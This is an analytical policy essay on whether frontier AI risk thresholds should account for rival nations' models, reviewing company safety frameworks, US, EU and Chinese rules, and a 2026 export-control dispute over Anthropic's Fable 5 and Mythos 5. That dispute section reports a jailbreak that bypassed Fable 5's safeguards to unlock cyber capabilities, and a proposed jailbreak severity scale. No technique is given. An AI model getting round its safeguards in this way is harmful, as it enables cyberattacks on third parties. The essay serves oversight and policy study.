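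OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, comes closest to addressing how small changes add up, but a company could still approve all of them by applying the condition to each one separately. A limit on the total increase since a fixed date would prevent this, and would amount to a threshold that ignores rivals' progress.

### If officials overrule the finding

A more practical objection is that a finding that ignores China may not matter, because officials who believe they are in a race will overrule it. They might well do so, and a blind finding does not guarantee that anyone will hold a model back.

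But an overruled finding is still more useful than none. At the fifth release in the alternating example, officials who used the fixed baseline would have to decide whether to allow a model with which 45% of novices succeed. If they used the moving baseline, their evaluators would tell them that the model had not crossed the threshold. If officials would have allowed the release whatever the danger, counting rivals in the finding would not have changed the outcome, but it would have hidden that they had accepted a risk.

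The objection is stronger if repeated conflict leads officials to weaken the evaluator or keep its findings secret. The White House had already told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. Evaluators can lower this risk by setting thresholds high enough that a finding is rare and plainly serious. If officials have to overrule a finding every month, they will probably stop reading them. Changing the measurement to avoid conflict would protect the evaluator's position, but officials would lose information they need from it.

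### Slowing down together

Other people want to change what the rival does, so that neither country has to choose between safety and its position in the race. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 calls for coordinated slowing, as does Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which accompanied his call for negotiations with China.

Recent theory gives this approach some support. In *Racing to Ruin*'s (2026) model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers countries that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could drive them towards a moratorium.

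It is uncertain whether the two governments can reach that point. In its reply to the distillation advisory, the Chinese ministry noted that their leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. But by December the ministry was also complaining about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Such disputes matter because greater enmity leads to less safety in the race models.

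Fixed thresholds would also make coordination easier. Two countries could agree not to release, without strict safeguards, any model that raises novices' success rate above 15%, and each could test its own models against that limit without settling who is ahead. If the limit were instead 10 points above the best existing model, each country's release would raise the limit for the other, and both could reach 45% without breaking the agreement.

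## What company frameworks and public rules say about rivals

Several companies already use fixed baselines of the kind such an agreement would need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, quotes two policies whose baselines would not change if a Chinese company released a new model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Google DeepMind measures its first weapons threshold against a baseline without generative AI.

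Both companies nevertheless let other developers' models affect how they respond once a model has crossed a threshold, and so does Anthropic. Under Meta's 2025 framework and Microsoft's, other models also affect whether a model is found to have crossed the threshold, and the same may be true of Amazon's. Public rules are similarly mixed.

### Anthropic's first policy and its competitor clause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, left rivals out almost completely. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring its own protections. A model reached ASL-3 if, for example, access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic (2023) explained in a footnote that this baseline excluded other advanced AI systems. The company could later move a model down a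 level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but it would not count the effects of other companies' language models. It wrote that just because other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk in the same document covered large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". On its own, that wording resembles Meta's later test, under which a model can be excused because an equivalent one exists. The footnote largely ruled out that excuse by excluding other AI systems from the baseline.

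The 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. A rival could justify an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic's example, in which a clearly bad actor was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

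The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), added a competitor clause, though Anthropic still presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the clause, as Williams and colleagues quote it from the May 2025 revision, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

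Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception required a rival so dangerous that someone had to stop it, while the 2024 clause required only a competitor that was dangerous and less careful. In 2023 Anthropic did not accept another company's dangerous model as an excuse, but by 2024 it reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be "small" if such a model existed. The 2024 clause applied only to safeguards, not to the threshold finding.

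### How a pause came to depend on Anthropic's lead

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund call the result its most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

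Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description overlooks the policy's clause about competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the policy's rewrite, more exactly notes that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

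The thresholds in Version 3.4, the July text, still mostly do not depend on what rivals do. A model crosses the one for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for automated research has two tests: whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and whether AI progress has doubled its earlier pace, or is about to, for reasons that probably include automation. Neither test requires comparing a model with a competitor's.

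Anthropic considers competitors when deciding whether it has to delay development and deployment. It commits in advance to a delay only in the situations described in an appendix on competitors. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
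| Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and has weak protections, which is how American officials usually describe China, so Anthropic has not committed to delay in that situation. A single such competitor removes the first two commitments, because the first requires that no competitor be close and the second that all of them be careful. Anthropic also hasn't promised to delay a model that crosses only the weapons threshold, however far ahead the company is.

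The standard of proof weakens the first commitment further. The promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have a comparable model, so it doesn't bind Anthropic when the company is unsure how close a secretive rival is. Anthropic also doesn't define "soon" in months. With Chinese models four to eight months behind on most measurements, reasonable people could disagree about whether the condition is met. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

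In notes on an April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company later used this freedom. In November 2026, Dario Amodei said that, to improve security, it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

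The Straits Times reports that Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommended 60 to 90 days. The difference resembles the split in Anthropic's policy between what the company does alone and what it wants everyone to do. Anthropic accepted the real burdens of these steps without a rival's agreement, but outsiders cannot hold it to the longer wait, which it never promised.

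### What Anthropic has to disclose about competitors

The 2026 policy better separates the estimate of danger from the argument about rivals. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by other developers' models.

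Anthropic has extra duties if the absolute risk across the industry is high and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal contribution to that risk is small. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it too.

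A reader of such a report should be able to see the danger before the case for accepting it. The weak point is that Anthropic itself judges whether the comparison played a major role. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for it.

Rivals can also make Anthropic's recommended safeguards stricter. Model weights need better protection against theft as models become more capable, and Anthropic bases the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. A powerful foreign state that rejects such a regime would therefore be a reason for tighter security. Developers that accept the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

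### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, did not mention marginal risk relative to competitors. The April 2025 version added the competitor clause, which covers models with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two upper levels. Once OpenAI has confirmed that another developer has such a model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own in that area. The text in Williams and colleagues allows this only if OpenAI meets four conditions:

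1. it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
4. it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's was. OpenAI has to confirm that something has already happened, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. A model that a rival has developed but not released can count as such an event. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI took on no duty to press for regulation.

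The wording of OpenAI's Critical level could allow a rival's progress to affect a finding. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the definition as a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". If a Chinese model had already created such a threat, someone could argue that the next model to do so had a precedent and was therefore only High. OpenAI doesn't seem to read its definition this way. It designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, and *Path to Astra* explained the designation without referring to what other models could do. It said that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

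The April 2025 clause may not last. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company might be tempted to relax a safeguard with that much overhead if a competitor did without it, so it matters more than it did in 2025 whether the new framework keeps the clause, and on what conditions. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it designated Astra. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, monitors and safeguards models from research to release.

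### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors either. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind may adjust the recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company adds that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

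Microsoft considers other models earlier, when it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Its evaluators assess the uplift that the model provides over available tools, "including currently available open-weights models", so a strong Chinese open-weight release could lower the level that Microsoft assigns to its own model. Amazon's thresholds refer to material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". A downloadable Chinese model is also an existing tool, although the example of internet search suggests an older kind of baseline.

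| Policy | Where a rival enters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Safeguards | They may fall if a less careful developer passes the same threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Pause | Promised delays depend on Anthropic's lead and competitors' safety |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards | They may fall on four conditions |
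| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safeguards | Security may fall if public models are similar and less secure |
| Meta, February 2025, since replaced | Threshold | A model must be a unique cause to count as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Baseline | Open-weight models reduce the measured uplift |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Baseline, possibly | "Existing tools" may include other models |

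The effects are harder for outsiders to see in the last three policies. If OpenAI used its clause, it would have to tell the public that it was lowering its safeguards. If a Chinese model led Microsoft's evaluators to rate a model medium instead of high, the company would never have required the stricter safeguards, so it would have none to lower.

The policies can also affect one another. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which could lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Because other companies compare their models with Meta's, a release that Meta justified by its benefits could let a competitor lower its own safeguards without showing any benefit.

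### How reviewers judge the clauses

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic replaced its clause when it rewrote its framework in 2026, and as late as July it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, "has not yet arisen". Reviewers have therefore had to judge the clauses by their wording.

The broadest review, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to criteria that no company could meet.

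SaferAI's researchers warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards over time. They group the practice with other forms of discretion, such as promises that a company "may consider" an action and policies that don't make clear who can veto a release. These make each other worse. For example, a clause that depends on whether a rival's safeguards are "equivalent" would be less worrying if the policy named an independent person to decide. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

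*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures only whether commitments appear in a document, not how good they are or whether the company keeps them. Anthropic's 34% score was for a policy that it replaced two months later.

Williams and colleagues conclude that companies should not treat comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They also warn that a developer that installs safeguards against a risk and later weakens them because of a competitor could struggle to argue in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, since the earlier safeguards would show that the developer had foreseen it.

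### American institutions and state laws

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he assigned it to evaluate American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. His announcement set no threshold for any of these tasks. CAISI can compare GLM-5.2 with an American model in one report and assess the American model's dangers in another, but its mandate doesn't specify whether the first report should influence the second.

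Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can have all of these whatever China does, but the accord is voluntary. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework would have to accept any competitor clause the framework contains. The Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton could give federal agencies a common rule on whether threshold findings should take rival nations' progress into account.

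State law is more specific. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. Two equivalent models can both contribute materially, so an American model could still fall within the definition if a Chinese equivalent existed.

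The same definition exempts information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website that contains the same dangerous instructions, but not a Chinese chatbot. This exception is close to the rule in Anthropic's 2023 footnote, but it is legally binding and covers only information, not other kinds of help such as carrying out a cyberattack.

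California's law keeps rivals' models out of part of its definition of danger, but it leaves companies room to consider them when setting safeguards, because developers write their own frameworks. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework includes a competitor clause and the developer meets its conditions, lowering safeguards would arguably comply with the framework. A developer without such a clause would have to amend its framework first and publish the reasons.

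New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

### The Diffusion Rule and the best open-weight model

For a few months in 2025, an American regulation tied the control of a closed model to what others had released. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations.

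The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had passed 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for controls could therefore rise without any official changing the rule. For example, two American closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations might both need licences. If a developer anywhere then released an open-weight model more powerful than the first but less powerful than the second, only the second would still need one.

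The substitution argument is strongest here, because an export licence for weights is meant to stop a foreign buyer from possessing a model, and it achieves little if the buyer can download a better one. Attackers may not know of the rival's model or find it convenient, but that matters little when the buyer is a government or a large company with its own data centre. But the exemption concerns only whether a licence requirement would keep a capability out of foreign hands. It doesn't follow that the exempt model is safe to release at home, or that its developer could drop its protections against misuse.

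The exemption also meant that a Chinese developer could have loosened American controls on slightly weaker closed models by publishing a strong open-weight model. It would have had to give its own model away, which limits the temptation.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries placed in a lower tier for chip exports. These reasons had nothing to do with the comparison between closed and open-weight models, so the withdrawal is not evidence of whether the comparison would have worked.

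### European rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a developer has extra duties depends on how its model compares with others. The duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Under the EU AI Act, equalling the best Chinese model is a reason to regulate a European model. A marginal-risk threshold based on the best available model would let the same European model pass, because it adds little marginal risk. Rival progress can still take a model out of the Act's high-impact category, since a model that equalled the most advanced models in January may be well behind them by December. The Act limits this effect by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point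 operations, a figure that doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. The European Commission can amend the figure, and a developer can try to show that its model should be an exception.

Developers in this category can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code treats comparisons with rivals differently for security, which protects a model's weights from theft, and for safety, which covers how the model behaves and how people use it. On security, it exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense for nearly the same reason as the Diffusion Rule, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one already available for download. The exemption is stricter than Google DeepMind's provision, because a model about as capable as the downloadable one doesn't qualify.

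On safety, Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the Code allows a company to assess its risks relative to competitors. The Code requires each company to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Capability-based tiers favour a rival-blind finding, but companies may also add risk estimates, which could include a moving baseline. European regulators could remove the doubt by stating which baselines are acceptable.

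### China

China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mostly with the content produced by services offered to the public. They require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion, but set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities like those in American company policies. The closest Chinese equivalent is a voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and its "red lines" mark risks that a developer should not accept.

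## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The department cited no published threshold, either Anthropic's or its own. Anthropic objected that other models could do the same things. It first compared Fable 5 with an American competitor, and within days the argument included Chinese models.

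### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The company therefore considered the underlying model dangerous, and its case for releasing Fable 5 depended on the safeguards.

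Within days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass those safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on June 11. The next day senior officials held three calls with Dario Amodei and urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He defended the safeguards and argued that the reported problem was narrow. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and had not provided details of the threat.

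Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for all customers that night.

On June 26 Lutnick partly eased the order. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his second letter Lutnick mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risks of the models reaching people who should not have them, and called the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed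 in place. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic specified that it would give government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, report serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. None of these reported conditions depends on what a Chinese model can do.

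### What the government disclosed

Commerce did not publish the June 12 letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Its report, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite two legal provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

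The second provision suggests officials worried about who might use the models. But Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country, and he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the order had no exemption for models weaker than the best open-weight one.

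Officials gave further reasons anonymously. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also told the outlet that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

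In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the clearest public explanation when he told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. S&P Global's account of his testimony includes no test result and no level of risk that the models had exceeded.

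### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made two arguments. The first was that Amazon's technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. This is a claim about absolute risk, and it would hold even if no other AI model existed. The second was that the capability shown was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)". This is a claim about marginal risk, with the best available models as the baseline.

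The only competitor named in the statement was American, so an evaluator who excluded Chinese models but counted domestic ones could have accepted the whole argument.

Anthropic published more detail on June 30. It said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Five were Anthropic's own, two were OpenAI's, and one was Kimi K2.7. Because the seven American models had the same result as the Chinese one, the argument did not depend on China. It relied more on Anthropic's own earlier releases.

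Independent support for the comparison is limited. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and concluded that it described ordinary defensive work. She had signed an open letter against the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the capabilities in the paper as "not cutting-edge". Neither is a replication by a second laboratory of Anthropic's tests on the eight models.

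CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which prompted further fixes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what the government wants. Neither account makes clear whether CAISI accepted the comparison with other models.

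The comparison also covered only what Amazon's report had demonstrated. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials other models could do the same, but the officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. If the technique did unlock the rest of the model's abilities, GPT-5.5 would be a poor substitute by Anthropic's own account, because the company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Axios reported in June, however, that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

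Anthropic's position had also changed since its 2023 policy, in which it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Besides pointing to the flaws in the report, it now argued that Fable 5's safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The first of the scale's four proposed criteria is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A better open-weight model from China could therefore lower a jailbreak's score. The other three criteria, which don't require comparison with another model, are how many harmful tasks the jailbreak works for, how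 much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could learn the technique.

### How China entered the dispute

One concern about China was that it might use the American models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* noted that Chinese access to Mythos could threaten national security and help China copy the model through distillation. But it was unclear which organisation had gained access, or how. This concern makes an American model look more dangerous. A rival-blind evaluator can take it into account, because the evaluator ignores other nations' models but not the harm their hackers could do with an American one.

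Others cited Chinese models as a reason to lift the order. By June 14, two days after the shutdown, more than 40 security leaders had signed the open letter, which Alex Stamos organised. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Chinese models like Kimi 2.7 could replicate the capability that had worried the government, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 100.

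The letter combined the substitution argument with the strategic one. The signatories pointed to Kimi, but they also warned that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind the best American models" and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries advanced. Both arguments can be true here if Chinese models matched Fable 5 only at the ability described in Amazon's report.

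GLM-5.2 could not have influenced the original order, because it came out afterwards. Asokan (2026), in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, dates its release to June 13, while CAISI gives June 16. Asokan adds that on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs.

The evidence for that match was narrow. Sivesind (2026), in *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, also cites tests by the security firm Semgrep, but the headline result of Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 32% at finding one type of access-control flaw, on a measure that counts both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 also beat Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Mythos. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests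 the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concluded that the public results did not prove that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos across offensive work as a whole. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

One of the conditions for substitution is that attackers know about GLM-5.2, and the evidence for that was better. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing its use for attacks. He added that much of the AI-generated malware seen so far wasn't very good.

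Some observers warned that the shutdown would help Chinese developers. According to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*, venture capitalists and technology leaders said it gave overseas rivals a chance to close the gap. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* predicted that American companies would become more cautious and so more likely to be overtaken. Neither article measured any Chinese gain. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which is 7% to 10% of the six- to nine-month lead that David Sacks estimated that month. This percentage probably overstates the loss, because the order did not stop American companies' research.

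### Whether Chinese progress caused the reversal

Lutnick didn't mention any Chinese model when he lifted the controls, though the timing could suggest that officials gave way because of GLM-5.2. He did say that the government's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", but this is a common phrase in American AI policy.

Ghaffary and Eastland write that the key to the reversal was easing White House concerns about people getting around the safeguards. Anthropic's engineers had begun meeting officials by June 15, at most two days after GLM-5.2 came out. If officials had decided that Chinese models made the restriction pointless, they would have had little reason to reject Anthropic's first fixes and demand better ones. Officials might still have worked faster because they were worried about falling behind.

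It is also unclear exactly which changes satisfied the government, as both Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time. So the public evidence shows only that the reversal coincided with GLM-5.2's rise. It doesn't rule out an influence that officials didn't disclose.

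### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government's treatment of OpenAI is further evidence that Chinese progress had not made officials more permissive. On June 26, when GLM-5.2 had been available for at least ten days, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House had asked for this limit because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

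Both companies ended up that day with a new model that only approved organisations could use. But OpenAI had shown the government its model's capabilities before the launch and received a request, whereas Anthropic received a binding order three days after its launch. Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing before the release, so cooperation alone doesn't explain the difference.

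Officials also gave different reasons for wanting to limit the two models, citing GPT-5.6's capabilities and a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. GPT-5.5 faced no comparable restriction, even though Anthropic had publicly said it had the same ability. Officials may have rejected Anthropic's comparison, or accepted it but considered it irrelevant. They may also have acted mainly because they distrusted the company, as the complaint about "recklessness" suggests.

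### What each kind of evaluator would have had to find

If a published threshold had barred a model from giving attackers substantial help with serious cyberattacks while its safeguards were on, any evaluator would first have had to establish how much of the underlying model's ability the reported technique unlocked, and how reliably. That question concerns only Fable 5, and it was the main factual disagreement between Anthropic and the officials.

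A rival-blind evaluator with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, would then have measured how much more the unlocked ability helped attackers than those tools did. A rival-aware evaluator, who counts other nations' models, would also have had to test Kimi K2.7 in the form an attacker could run and estimate how many attackers would switch to it. By June 30, that evaluator would have had to do the same for GLM-5.2.

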